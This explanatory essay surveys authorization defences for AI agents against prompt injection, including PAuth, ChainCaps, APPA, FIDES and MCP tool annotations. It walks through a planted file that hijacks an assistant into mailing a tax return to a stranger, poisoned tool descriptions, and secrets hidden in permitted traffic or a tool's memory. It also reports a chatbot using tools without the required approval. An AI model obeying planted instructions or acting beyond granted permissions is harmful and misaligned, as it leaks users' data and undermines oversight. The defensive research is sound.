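The user's request contains most of what a precise permission needs: one file, one recipient and one message. A program could therefore try to write the permission from the request, so the user wouldn't have to fill in a form or learn a rule language. But the program would need a language model to read the request, and if the model misreads it, the permission could be wrong.

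### Turning instructions into rules

In a 2025 proposal of this kind, South and colleagues distinguish *task scoping*, which limits the work an agent may do, from *resource scoping*, which limits the files, services and tools it may use. Resource limits are easier to enforce, because a company has a finite list of folders and ordinary software can check each access against it. Nobody can break "draft a financial report" down into such a list in advance. Stating the limits in the agent's prompt isn't reliable either, since a model may interpret a phrase like "sensitive data" differently in different contexts.

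Their compromise takes natural language as input but enforces a formal rule:

1. A user writes that the agent may read and write the directories about "projectAlpha", but not the financial folders.
2. A language model translates this into a formal permission language. It lists the projectAlpha resources and denies access to "financials2023".
3. The user reviews the rule, corrects it if necessary and approves it.

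For the invoice, this could produce a rule that gives the assistant access to only the invoices folder, and not to the tax return. Sending only to Ana's address is a task limit, though, and South and colleagues treat task limits mainly as guidance for the agent, so a hijacked assistant could still send every invoice to a stranger.

South and colleagues also expect problems with the translation. The model may get it wrong, and users may miss subtle errors, especially in long rules. An attacker who can influence the prompt may get the model to write an overly broad rule. Old instructions may no longer fit as new folders appear. They didn't test how often these problems occur.

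Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured a simpler version, in which a model reads a task description and predicts the permissions it needs. The dataset has 600 office tasks at an invented company, each labelled with the smallest sufficient set from 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email. Noyan trained a small model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 of the tasks and compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, which received six examples. The results on the other 100 tasks were:

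| Share of tasks with | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one unnecessary permission | 23% | 42% |
| At least one needed permission missing | 21% | 11% |

Neither model met the standard Noyan had set beforehand, that needed permissions be missing in fewer than 10% of tasks. The small model was still useful when combined with limits based on an employee's department. Those limits alone removed 27.9% of the agent's access, weighted by risk, and adding the model's predictions raised this to 84.4%. The higher figure includes needed permissions that the model wrongly removed.

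Even a perfect prediction of the permissions a task needs would have the same weakness as a scope, because permission to send external email covers every recipient and attachment. PAuth, which Sharma and colleagues propose as a replacement for scopes, also derives the values in each call.

### How PAuth checks a call

In PAuth, each server works out for itself what an honest agent would ask it to do. Suppose a user adds a condition to the earlier request about the Citi balance: "If my Citi card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account." PAuth proceeds as follows:

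1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't change it unnoticed.
2. The servers receive the signed text and descriptions of the available tools.
3. Each server's own language model translates the task into a short program. It may contain only tool calls, assignments, conditions, simple arithmetic and a few operations on lists. If the model still breaks these limits after two retries, the server authorizes nothing.
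4. Ordinary code extracts the part of the program that determines the call this server should receive. Sharma and colleagues call this part a *natural-language slice*.
5. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns 1,200 in a signed *envelope*, which ties the number to the call that produced it.
6. The agent calls Chase and attaches Citi's envelope. Chase checks the signature and compares the call with its slice.

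Chase never runs the program. It only uses the slice as a description of the call to expect, which looks roughly like this:

```
balance = Citi.getBalance(my Citi card)
require balance > 1000
Chase.transfer(my Chase account, my Citi card, balance / 4)
```

With a balance of $1,200, the condition holds and the amount is $1,200 / 4 = $300. Chase accepts a transfer of $300 to the Citi card. If the agent tries to transfer $301, or $300 to someone called John, Chase asks the user about that transfer. The agent can't justify a larger payment by inventing a balance, because it can't produce Citi's signature. If the balance were $800, Chase would ask about any transfer.

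The recipient can depend on data too. In one test task, the user asks the agent to refund $10 to a friend who has just sent that amount. The bank accepts the payment only if it goes to the account its records list as the sender.

Only the third step uses a language model, and it runs once per task at each server. The agent can still attempt any call, including one prompted by an injection, but only calls that fit the task go through without the user's approval.

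Sharma and colleagues say that no permission remains once the agent has finished the task. However, the matching procedure they describe checks a call's values and conditions, not whether the server has already accepted the same call. Unless the server also records accepted calls, a hijacked agent might be able to make the $300 payment twice. Sharma and colleagues do leave a related problem to the server, in which an agent replays an authorized call from another session.

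### What the evaluation measured

Sharma and colleagues adapted tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Shi and colleagues tested Progent, and added five shopping tasks. This gave them 100 legitimate tasks in banking, chat, travel, office work and shopping. They also wrote 634 adversarial calls, which changed a value such as the amount or recipient, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition. They tested two versions of the tasks:

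| Wording | Tasks completed without a prompt | Adversarial calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Reworded where necessary | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

"Blocked" means that the server asks the user, since PAuth never refuses a call by itself. The other 29 original tasks left out a value or required the agent to look it up in a file or message. One was to update next month's rent payment, but it didn't include the new amount. The researchers added the missing details, so 71% is probably a better guide than 100% to how PAuth would handle ordinary requests. Benchmark designers wrote the original requests, and real users may be vaguer.

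GPT-4.1 translated the tasks in the main runs. The researchers also tried GPT-5 Mini, a preview of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on parts of the benchmark, and all four models correctly translated every task they received. Translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task on average, depending on the model and the type of task, and each server has to pay for its own translations. Results were the same whether the tools ran inside AgentDojo or as separate MCP servers.

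The 634 blocked calls don't test the uncertain step, which is the translation from task to slice, because none of the adversarial calls attacked it. Once a server has the right slice, an exact comparison rejects any altered value, just as a scope check was certain to let altered values through. Two of the researchers checked the slices for all 100 tasks by hand and found no errors. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, and harder tasks could have a higher one.

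Nobody seems to have repeated the evaluation independently, but later studies have tested related ideas. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) limits agents to the actions and resources that each task needs, but the researchers supplied these limits themselves. It therefore tests how the limits are enforced, but not whether they can be derived from the user's words.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) uses a policy generated from the task. Four agents cooperate to fix a bug in a small Python project, and a program writes the policy before any of them reads planted text. The policy removes access that the task doesn't need, but it applies to all four agents. If one agent needs to write a file for the legitimate fix, the policy also allows an agent that has followed planted instructions to write it. The paper therefore proposes separate permissions for each agent.

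An agent can also end up with too much access after a correct call. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a task that allows an agent to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The price, order and receipt are all correct, but the computer comes with administrator credentials, which a check on the outgoing call can't catch. Zhu and Wang propose withholding anything an agent acquires until a program has checked what access it gives.

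### The invoice under PAuth

The invoice request leaves out the file's name, so it resembles the 29 tasks that needed a prompt. PAuth has a placeholder for values that depend on a language model's judgement, and no actual value can match it. Picking the June invoice from a list of search results is probably such a judgement. If so, the file server would ask the user before opening a file, and the mail server would ask again before sending it to Ana.

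The agent can avoid these questions by finding the file name first and then proposing a new text for the user to read and sign, with the name highlighted: "Email **invoice-june.pdf** from my files to ana@example.com." The search also needs authorization, so the user would have to sign a small search task beforehand.

The planted file in the earlier example led the assistant to make six calls. PAuth would treat them like this:

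| Call | Original request | Reworded request |
|---|---|---|
| Search for "june invoice" | accepts | not needed |
| Open invoice-june.pdf | asks | accepts |
| Open invoice-june-corrected.pdf | asks | asks |
| Open tax-return-2025.pdf | asks | asks |
| Send tax-return-2025.pdf to a stranger | asks | asks |
| Send invoice-june.pdf to ana@example.com | asks | accepts |

Scopes allowed all six calls. Here the reworded request allows exactly the two that the user wants. With the original request, the user has to go through a similar series of dialogs, approving the right calls and refusing the wrong ones.

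PAuth would also catch a hijacked assistant that attaches the tax return under the invoice's name. A mail server can't detect this swap with a structured permission alone. With PAuth, the attachment comes with an envelope in which the file server has signed the call that produced it. If that call opened tax-return-2025.pdf, it doesn't match the slice, whatever the assistant names the attachment.

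This works only if both servers use PAuth. If only the file server used it, that server would still require approval before opening the tax return, but the mail server would accept any message, including one that sends the June invoice to a stranger.

The file server's signature proves where a file is stored but not who wrote it. Suppose the mail server's model translates "the June invoice" as the first search result instead of using the placeholder. Nobody would get a prompt, and if the planted file came first, Ana would receive it rather than the real invoice. If it were a forged invoice with the attacker's bank details, she might pay it.

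### Ambiguous requests and wrong translations

Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem from authorization. They suggest that the agent restate its understanding of a task for the user to confirm, the way a travel agent reads back an itinerary.

This works better if the agent notices that something is unclear, and agents often don't. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports five cases with verbs that could mean different actions, such as "finalize" for saving or sending and "clear" for archiving or deleting. No model pointed out the ambiguity in any of the five. When a model happened to choose the safer meaning, the paper calls this "safety-by-luck". *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents complied less well when a task's limits were unclear, and seldom asked about them. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests phrases such as "the old one" that match several objects, as "the June invoice"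 would if there were two.

PAuth partly protects against misreadings by comparing the agent's reading of the task with the server's. If they differ, the user gets a question. But the two models may well make the same mistake. If both take "finalize the email" to mean sending it, the call matches the slice and the email goes out.

Sharma and colleagues also argue that a wrong translation is usually harmless. A server rejects every call that its rules don't cover, so a wrong rule mostly leads to an unnecessary question. To let an attack through, the rule would have to match the attacker's account number or amount by chance. This argument is convincing for wrong values but not for missing conditions. If Chase's model left out the words "over $1,000", Chase would accept a $200 payment on an $800 balance without any coincidence.

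One of the paper's examples contains what looks like a harmless translation error. A user has moved house and asks the bank to change the standing order for rent to the new landlord's account. The slice looks for an existing order that already pays the new landlord. The user's existing order would normally pay the old landlord, so the bank would find no match and ask the user. The task passed in the benchmark, so the test data presumably included an order that already paid the new landlord. If so, this suggests that checking slices by hand against test data can miss an error.

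*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 permission systems, doesn't count enforcement as deterministic if a language model writes the enforcement code. PAuth is a borderline case, because fixed code applies the rules but the content of the rules depends on the model.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* raises a similar concern about Verifiable Intent, a standard that Mastercard and Google released in 2026. The standard uses cryptography to tie an agent's purchase to limits a person approved, such as the amount, the merchant and the time window. It also carries the user's open-ended instructions but does not claim to enforce them. The paper calls the engineering sound but the name misleading, because nobody can verify that an action matches what a person wanted. A PAuth signature likewise proves what the user wrote but not that the server's model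 understood it.

### Can a manipulated prompt widen the permission?

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* objects that PAuth is circular. If the model that needs authorization also writes the policy, a manipulated prompt could make it give itself more authority.

The objection as stated doesn't fit PAuth well, because the server's model, not the agent's, writes the program. Sharma and colleagues add that the server's model has no access to outside data such as web pages, and conclude that prompt injection can't reach it.

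The objection applies better to some products. Michael and Roesner tested Anthropic's Claude chatbot in May and June 2026 with its tool permissions set to "Needs approval". Claude sometimes used tools without asking, in one case to create an email draft. When they asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't strong evidence, but the researchers also found that the call was marked as not requiring approval. The user had no rule to inspect and could turn this behaviour off only by revoking access to the tool.

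PAuth can still be manipulated through what surrounds the user's words. A hijacked agent can propose the reworded task, and security then depends on the user noticing any wrong value in the highlighted part.

An attacker could also exploit tool descriptions. The user signs only the task text, but each server's model also receives the schemas of all tools on the connected servers. If the schemas include free-text descriptions, the dishonest receipts.example.net could hide an instruction in one for the bank's model to add a second transfer. The limits on the program wouldn't prevent this, because an extra transfer is valid code, and the bank would then accept the attacker's payment as part of the task. The evaluation didn't include such an attack. Servers could reduce the risk by passing on only the names and types of other servers' tools, though even a name can mislead a model.

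Noyan acknowledges that predicting permissions has the same weakness, because the model will grant too much if an attacker has altered the task description. Each department's limits still apply, so the damage can't exceed what the department is allowed to do.

*Authorization Architectures* suggests three ways to reduce the dependence on a model. The system could show the user a readable summary of the permission to approve or narrow. Organisations could approve templates for common tasks in advance. Researchers could develop a formal account of what natural-language permissions mean, though nobody has yet done so with guarantees. A template seems practical for the invoice. With "Send one file to one contact", the model would fill in only the file and the contact, so a mistake couldn't add a payment or a second recipient.

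### Do users read what they sign?

PAuth assumes that users carefully review every task before they submit it. This is easier than reviewing every call. Of the 100 test tasks, 44 needed at least three calls and 26 at least five, and many of those calls contained intermediate values that the user never mentioned. But the task text may come with details that are hard to check, such as account numbers. A user who signs a payment to "my Citi card" has to notice if the attached number belongs to someone else.

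When a call doesn't match, PAuth relies on the user again. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied such decisions with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. The participants approved many of these seven:

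| When the participant got a prompt | Unrequested actions approved |
|---|---|
| For every action | 40% |
| For actions that a model had flagged | 46% |
| For kinds of action where the participant had chosen "ask" in advance | 67% |

The last figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because those participants never saw prompts for actions they had already allowed or banned. The middle row is discouraging for PAuth. The model cut prompts from 18 to 10 and flagged all seven unrequested actions, yet participants approved slightly more of those actions. The prompts stated the recipient, data or amount involved, as PAuth's do, so concrete details weren't enough to prevent these approvals.

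Most of Yan's unrequested actions looked helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, and participants didn't risk real money. People would probably be more suspicious of a request to send their tax return to a stranger. A forged invoice for Ana more closely resembles Yan's examples, because it looks like part of the task.

PAuth also needs someone to answer its questions. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* describes an agent that pays a deposit on a flat and then has to stop because the letting agency demands excessive documents. The security check works, but the user loses the deposit. PAuth would ask the user what to do, but the user would still lose the deposit if nobody answered in time.

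### Who gets to read the request

PAuth's servers check calls against the user's request, so they need to see it. In the invoice task, the file service would learn Ana's address and that she is the user's accountant, though it needs neither to open a file. With OAuth, the file service receives only a token and a search.

Sharma and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because a server can't check whether an agent is following a task without information about that task. They add that a server receives values from other servers only when its own slice includes them. In the bank example, Chase receives the Citi balance because it needs that balance to compute the payment.

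This reasoning covers the servers that take part in a task, but in the implementation a proxy sends the signed text to every connected server. If a user had ten connected services, all ten would receive the text of each task. If one of them were receipts.example.net, an attacker would get a running record of what the user asks the assistant to do. Sending the text only to the servers involved would help, but the agent isn't trustworthy enough to choose them alone.

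Organisations can also adopt PAuth without changing the services. Sharma and colleagues suggest a trusted gateway that holds the OAuth tokens, checks each call against the task and forwards accepted calls as ordinary OAuth requests. The file and mail services would presumably never receive the user's request. They would still check files:read and mail:send as they do now. The user would have to trust the gateway with the tokens and the text of every task.

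## Which rules can stop a leak that every scope allows?

PAuth stops the tax return from leaking by comparing each call with the user's request, so the servers involved need the text of that request. Other rules depend on what the agent has already read, and they require a record of the session and a list of who may receive which data.

### Why a check on one call misses the leak

A rule that allows messages to Ana lets through a summary of the June invoice and a paraphrased medical report alike, because the decision depends only on the call:

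*decision = f(call)*

It needs a second input:

*decision = f(call, what the agent has read so far)*

Scope checks and the Cedar rules that check a call's arguments both lack this second input. Tallam (2026) points out in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that such policy engines decide each request independently by design.

Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, ran scripted workflows against real MCP servers on an isolated network. Two controllers that checked each call separately blocked a write to a file that nobody had granted access to. But when a secret was sent as ordinary text to a permitted file or web address, both let it through, as did a setup with no checks.

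### Separating reading from sending

The simplest rule that takes earlier actions into account bars an agent that has read private data from sending anything outside for the rest of the session. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a more general version, a table that marks every ordered pair of tools as allowed, denied or flagged for audit. Paraphrasing the data doesn't help an attacker, because these rules don't depend on its wording.

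In the invoice task, this rule stops the message to the stranger. It also stops the message to Ana, because the user asked the assistant to read a file and then send it. The user could approve that message by hand, but the protection would then depend on the user's attention again.

The other way to remove the combination is to keep the private text away from the part of the system that decides where to send it. Some of Liu's controllers gave the agent a *handle*, which is a reference to a file without its contents. The agent can ask the controller to copy the file behind the handle to a destination, and the controller checks whether that destination may receive it. The table shows some of Liu's results:

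| Workflow | Checks on each call | Session rule | Handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a secret to a permitted private file | done | refused | done |
| Read a secret, then send an unrelated note | done | refused | done |
| Send a secret to a web address | leaked | blocked | blocked |
| Send a secret the agent already knew | leaked | blocked | leaked |
| Copy a secret with the wrong label | leaked | leaked | leaked |

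Handles did best in the first three rows, but they can't protect text that has already reached the agent, for example through the user's profile or an earlier conversation. The strictest version also refused to display a classified note to a user who had legitimately asked for it. For the invoice, a handle would be enough if the assistant could choose the file by its name, but if there were two June invoices, it might have to look inside them.

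### Following the data

The second family of rules lets the agent read and send, and labels the data. Much of the later work builds on two 2025 systems, CaMeL and FIDES.

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, works out the sequence of calls from the user's request alone, so text in a file can't change which calls the system makes. It also attaches to each value a record of where it may go. FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, labels the agent's data for *confidentiality* (who may read it) and *integrity* (whether it came from a trusted source). Ordinary code checks both labels before a tool runs. FIDES can also hide untrusted values from the planning model and have a separate, quarantined model answer questions about them.

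Labels normally only get stricter as data combines, so a policy has to specify when to relax them. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) uses *endorsement* to mean letting less trusted data influence a protected decision and *declassification* to mean releasing restricted data under a policy.

For the invoice, a confidentiality label is enough. Let R(x) be the set of people who may receive the data x. If the agent combines two pieces of data, the result may go only to people who may receive both:

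*R(x combined with y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)*

A message to a recipient *r* may leave only if *r* is in R(x) for every x that the agent has read.

### The planted file under a flow rule

The user, or a company on the user's behalf, could set the labels once by folder:

| Data | Who may receive it |
|---|---|
| File names from a search | the user and Ana |
| Files in the invoices folder | the user and Ana |
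| All other files | the user |

The planted file, "invoice-june-corrected.pdf", came from a stranger, so it sits outside the invoices folder. The hijacked assistant makes the same six calls as before:

| Call | Allowed recipients afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search for "june invoice" | the user and Ana | runs |
| Open invoice-june.pdf | the user and Ana | runs |
| Open invoice-june-corrected.pdf | the user | runs |
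| Open tax-return-2025.pdf | the user | runs |
| Send tax-return-2025.pdf to a stranger | the user | blocked |
| Send invoice-june.pdf to ana@example.com | the user | blocked |

The injection worked on the model, but the tax return did not leak. Stopping the leak did not require a model to interpret the user's request, and renaming the attachment would not have helped the attacker.

But Ana doesn't get her invoice. The rule assumes that anything the agent has read may have influenced the message, and the agent has now read two files that Ana isn't allowed to receive. Even without an attack, an assistant that opened a second, harmless file to check whether it was the right invoice could no longer write to Ana.

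### ChainCaps

In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an MCP proxy that applies this kind of rule to any sink. A sink is an operation with a limit on where it applies, such as sending to one web address or writing under one folder. Each value has a *budget*, the set of sinks it may still reach.

Someone writes a *manifest* for each tool. It sets the starting budget of any data the tool brings in, the sinks the tool can use, and an upper limit, called Pass, on the budget of the tool's output. When a tool combines several inputs, the proxy computes

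*B(output) = Pass(tool) ∩ B(input 1) ∩ … ∩ B(input k)*

Before a call that affects the outside world, the proxy identifies the sink from the call's arguments. It allows the call only if that sink is in the budget of every value that contributed to the call. The proxy can't observe which words in the context led the model to write something, so it keeps one budget for the whole context and applies it to everything the model writes.

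Budgets change only by intersection, so a call can go through without a special exception only if every source behind it allowed that destination from the start. This holds however many tools the data passes through, provided that the manifests are correct and the data moves through the proxy.

A single scale from "public" to "secret" would be a poor substitute for budgets, because it can't express that one file may go to Ana and another only to a doctor. With ten sinks, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of allowed destinations, so a system that gives each value a single label would need 1,024 labels. A budget needs ten yes-or-no entries.

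ChainCaps also accepts signed exceptions, each valid once for one sink and one set of source data. Such an exception would let the invoice go to Ana even though the planted file had narrowed the budget.

Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 legitimate ones, with three runs of each:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without ChainCaps | With ChainCaps | Legitimate tasks completed with ChainCaps |
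|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

Most of the attacks that still succeeded moved data where the proxy couldn't track it, for example by writing a script that ran later or by passing text between shell commands. The proxy added a median of 0.13 milliseconds per call.

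Jiang and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks against simplified models of two other defences. On the GPT-5.1 recordings, ChainCaps blocked 59.5%, and a version of FIDES with one label per value blocked 16.1%. The ChainCaps figure looks low next to the live results, but the percentages are consistent with counting all 168 attack runs per model, which would include runs in which the model never reached the forbidden step. The comparison is also weak evidence about the full FIDES system, which they didn't run.

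The 96% to 100% completion rates probably overstate how well ChainCaps handles everyday work. It wrongly refused 45% of a set of harder legitimate scenarios, and resetting the context budget between tasks reduced this to 20%. In Liu's test, it refused three of five legitimate workflows, the same three that the session rule refused, although Liu chose workflows that probe this boundary.

### APPA

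Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, focus on what an agent can do after a refusal. An APPA label consists of a set of permitted readers and a level of trust. When data is combined, the new label keeps only the readers permitted by both labels and the lower level of trust. The paper proves that once a label blocks a message, further reading cannot unblock it, because reading can never add permitted readers or raise the level of trust.

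APPA checks each call twice. The first check, before the call, uses the label that the agent would have after it. This matters for tools that read and send in one step, such as one in a test task that reads a confidential packet and emails it to outside lawyers. A checker that used the current label would approve the call and detect the confidential data only after the tool had sent it. The second check examines the tool's output before the model receives it.

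If a call would narrow the label, APPA doesn't run it unannounced. The agent has to accept the loss or take another route, and APPA lists the routes that the policy permits:

- An authority, which can be a fixed rule, a person or another model, approves one exact call. The approval doesn't carry over to the next call.
- A registered program produces a cleaned version of the data, for example with personal details removed.
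- The agent completes a missing step, such as logging a legal clearance before it sends contract terms.
- The agent opens the restricted data in a *branch*, which is a temporary copy of itself with its own label.

With the branch, the agent could still send Ana the invoice. The first check finds that opening "invoice-june-corrected.pdf" would remove Ana from the permitted readers, so the agent opens it in a branch and asks, yes or no, whether the file replaces the June invoice. The hidden instructions now act on the branch, which can open the tax return but can't mail it to the stranger. The main agent gets the answer without the file's text, so Ana remains a permitted reader and the agent sends her the original invoice. If the branch wrongly answers "yes", the main agent still can't send Ana the planted file, because the file's label excludes her. Under PAuth, a mistranslated request could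 let that forged invoice through.

The answer format is fixed in advance and excludes free text, but an answer can still carry information. A whole number up to 999,999 holds about 20 bits, which is enough to encode a yearly income from the tax return. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to whoever deploys APPA to decide who may receive a branch's answer and whether to trust it.

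The same label would stop an agent from revealing the chief executive's salary in a group chat. APPA treats the agent's reply as a message with recipients, so a reply based on salary data can't go to a channel whose members aren't allowed to read that data.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash on two benchmarks. AgentThreatBench has 24 short tasks with attacks. Bench-Corp, which they wrote themselves, has 20 longer office tasks. They compared APPA with a configuration of FIDES that they set up in Microsoft's agent framework. Half of the runs used prompts that encouraged the agent to follow instructions embedded in data. The ranges cover the three models:

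| Benchmark and prompt | APPA, tasks completed | APPA, attacks | FIDES setup, tasks completed | FIDES setup, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench, standard | 64–76% | 0% | 56–73% | 0–1% |
| AgentThreatBench, encouraged | 69–77% | 0% | 61–74% | 25–31% |
| Bench-Corp, standard | 87–90% | 0% | 41–42% | 30–34% |
| Bench-Corp, encouraged | 89–91% | 0% | 36–45% | 26–35% |

On Bench-Corp, agents with permissive rules completed 90% to 92.5% of tasks, so APPA reduced task completion very little there, mostly because agents had ways to continue after a refusal. Without the list of routes, GPT-5.6 Luna's completion rate fell from 88% to 35%, and without branches it fell to 56.5%. Successful attacks stayed at zero in both cases. These two figures are a good estimate of how far completion falls when a flow rule can only block an action.

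The comparison with FIDES is weaker because the FIDES policies didn't include several of the limits that Bench-Corp tests, such as exact recipients. It mainly shows what happens when those rules are missing. APPA also did worse than the FIDES setup on tasks that involve the agent's memory. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 protected runs, but those runs repeat only 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

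### Who writes the labels?

These rules depend on somebody knowing that files are private and that a calendar invitation can carry data out. In the ChainCaps tests, manifests written by experts blocked every attack and let every legitimate task finish. Manifests written with a checklist blocked 90.9% of attacks. Naive manifests blocked 27.3% and let only half of the legitimate tasks finish.

The obvious candidate is whoever makes the tool. MCP has a place for this, called *tool annotations*, in which a server describes each of its tools. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the four hints about behaviour and the values that clients should assume if a hint is missing:

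| Hint | Question it answers | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | false |
| destructiveHint | Can its changes delete or overwrite something? | true |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | false |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside parties? | true |

The defaults assume the worst. Many servers leave the hints out, however, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

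None of the four hints marks a tool as a source of private data or as a sink. A file reader would be read-only and closed, and a mail sender would be neither. A tool that fetches web pages is also read-only because it changes nothing, but an agent can leak the tax return through it. Clients most often use the hints to decide when to ask for confirmation, so a client that skips confirmation for every read-only tool would allow this leak. A client would stop it by blocking tools marked open-world once the session contains private data.

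A server can also supply false annotations for its tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July specification, requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The C# developer kit's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, adds that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on an untrusted server's annotations. Model Context Protocol's post on annotations recommends network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out.

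That rule may be stricter than necessary for flow control. A dishonest server gains by making a tool look safer than it is, so a client loses little security by believing any server that marks its tool as able to send data to outsiders. Clients could accept every hint that adds a restriction and require a trusted server only for hints that remove one.

Another option is to observe the tool instead of asking its maker. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) collect a tool's description, its system calls and its effects in a mock run, and turn them into facts for a set of logical rules. One rule could forbid network access after a tool has read sensitive files. On 16 tools, half of them malicious, the rules made the right decision in 88% of cases. Analysing the source code as well exposed more dangerous behaviour but also led to more refusals of harmless tools with broad abilities.

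A language model can also write the labels. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) has one model list the private information in everything the agent reads, and a second step passes, generalises or blocks each outgoing message. *Environment Steering* (2026) has a model write the rules, with instructions to restrict the recipient instead of scanning the message for suspicious content. It also tells the model not to write rules for tools that at worst read or search. That could leave web searches unguarded, although they are sinks too.

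### One wrong label is enough

Labels fail in a way that the usual test scores hide. Suppose an author mislabels each private source with probability *p*, so that its data may leave, and makes *M* independent labelling decisions. The chance that at least one path out is open is

*1 − (1 − p)^M*

Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, ran this case through ChainCaps with invented sets of tools, of which 30% were private sources, and an error rate of 8%:

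| Tools | Private sources | Attacks blocked | Tool sets with an open path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 92% | 22% |
| 50 | 15 | 92% | 71% |
| 200 | 60 | 92% | 99% |

An open implementation of APPA made the same decision as ChainCaps on all 488,400 paths in a paired test. Using one instead of the other made no difference to these leaks, because both enforced the label as written and the label was wrong.

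Real errors aren't independent. Karunanithi had 15 models write labels and found that a model that was too generous with one source tended to be too generous with others. By that measure, a set of 200 tools behaves more like five independent decisions than 60, and about 35% of such sets would have an open path. The models' labels for 114 real MCP tools blocked 89% of attacks but left an open path in nine of the 15 sets.

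Three leading models gave a source too much freedom in 27 of 57 cases when they had only the tool's description, and in none of 57 when they also had the company's exact rule. This suggests a company should write down where each kind of data may go and let a strong model apply those rules to each tool.

### A scope catalogue that marks its sinks

The service behind a scope is better placed to label it than the maker of an MCP server, because it enforces the scope and has a list of the methods that the scope allows. No large provider seems to publish such labels, but a catalogue could look like this:

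```
{
  "files:read":    { "private_data": true,  "outside_text": true,
                     "can_reach": [] },
  "mail:send":     { "private_data": false, "outside_text": false,
                     "can_reach": ["anyone"] },
  "calendar:edit": { "private_data": true,  "outside_text": true,
                     "can_reach": ["invited guests"] }
}
```

The first two fields and the last correspond to Willison's three capabilities. A client could use them to count the paths from sources to sinks before it asks for consent. When an assistant that already holds files:read requests mail:send, the consent screen could warn that the assistant will be able to email the user's files to anyone. A user choosing between calendar permissions would see that one of them can be used to send data out. A proxy could also use the same entries as cautious starting labels.

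The catalogue would be a small addition to OAuth, since the scope strings and tokens could stay as they are. It wouldn't determine which file may be sent to Ana. It also wouldn't cover tools that need no scope, such as a built-in web browser, so the agent's own software would have to label those.

### Data hidden in permitted messages

Flow rules miss data hidden in traffic they allow. In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) confined coding agents in a strict sandbox and tried 74 attacks on it. Two succeeded, both by encoding a secret into traffic to an address that the policy permitted.

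*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) describes a leak through a tool's hidden memory. The tool extracts text from scanned documents through an outside service. It keeps a salary sheet from an earlier call and adds it to the next request, which should contain only an invoice. The destination is on the permitted list, the tool has a valid signature, and the reply carries the invoice's label. MCPGuard-Dynamic, Meta's runtime defence, missed the leak in every trial, although it blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address. Labelling in the style of CaMeL and FIDES relies on the assumption that a tool's output depends only on its current input, which is false for a tool with a hidden memory.

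To prevent such leaks, Aun and colleagues run each call in fresh copies of the tool and give each copy only the data that its destination may receive. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, while the other defences they tested leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. This method protects against dishonest tools, but it relies on the flow rule to handle injected instructions.

Whether an agent's owner should accept these drawbacks depends partly on how often the model falls for attacks. In Liu's tests, planted text reached GPT-6.1 Sol in 141 of 144 sessions, and the model never tried to follow the instructions in it. DeepSeek V4 Pro carried out the attacker's goal in four of 17 unprotected sessions with one type of attack. For a strong model facing known attacks, a flow rule may block legitimate work far more often than it prevents theft. But Liu's attacks came from fixed templates or were revised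 at most once, and a determined attacker can keep trying.

### Agreeing on what a label means

A company that routes all its agents through one proxy can write its own labels. But the user in the invoice example uses file and mail services from different vendors, and a label helps only if both services interpret it the same way. The file service's label might allow "Ana", while the mail service has only ana@example.com or a mailing list that includes her. APPA leaves this matching to separate programs that look up group members, and a mistake in one of them would widen every label that mentions the group.

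Even MCP's single hint about outside parties has no fixed meaning. "External" can mean outside the company's network or outside the user's own machine, depending on where the server runs. By March 2026, developers had filed five proposals for new annotations or related features, including one on trust and sensitivity from GitHub and OpenAI, which had run into gaps in production. The charter of the interest group that MCP set up to reconcile the proposals lists six. The group can recommend changes but can't make them, and it hasn't settled whether a tool's results should carry labels. A flow rule would need those labels to treat two files from the same tool differently.
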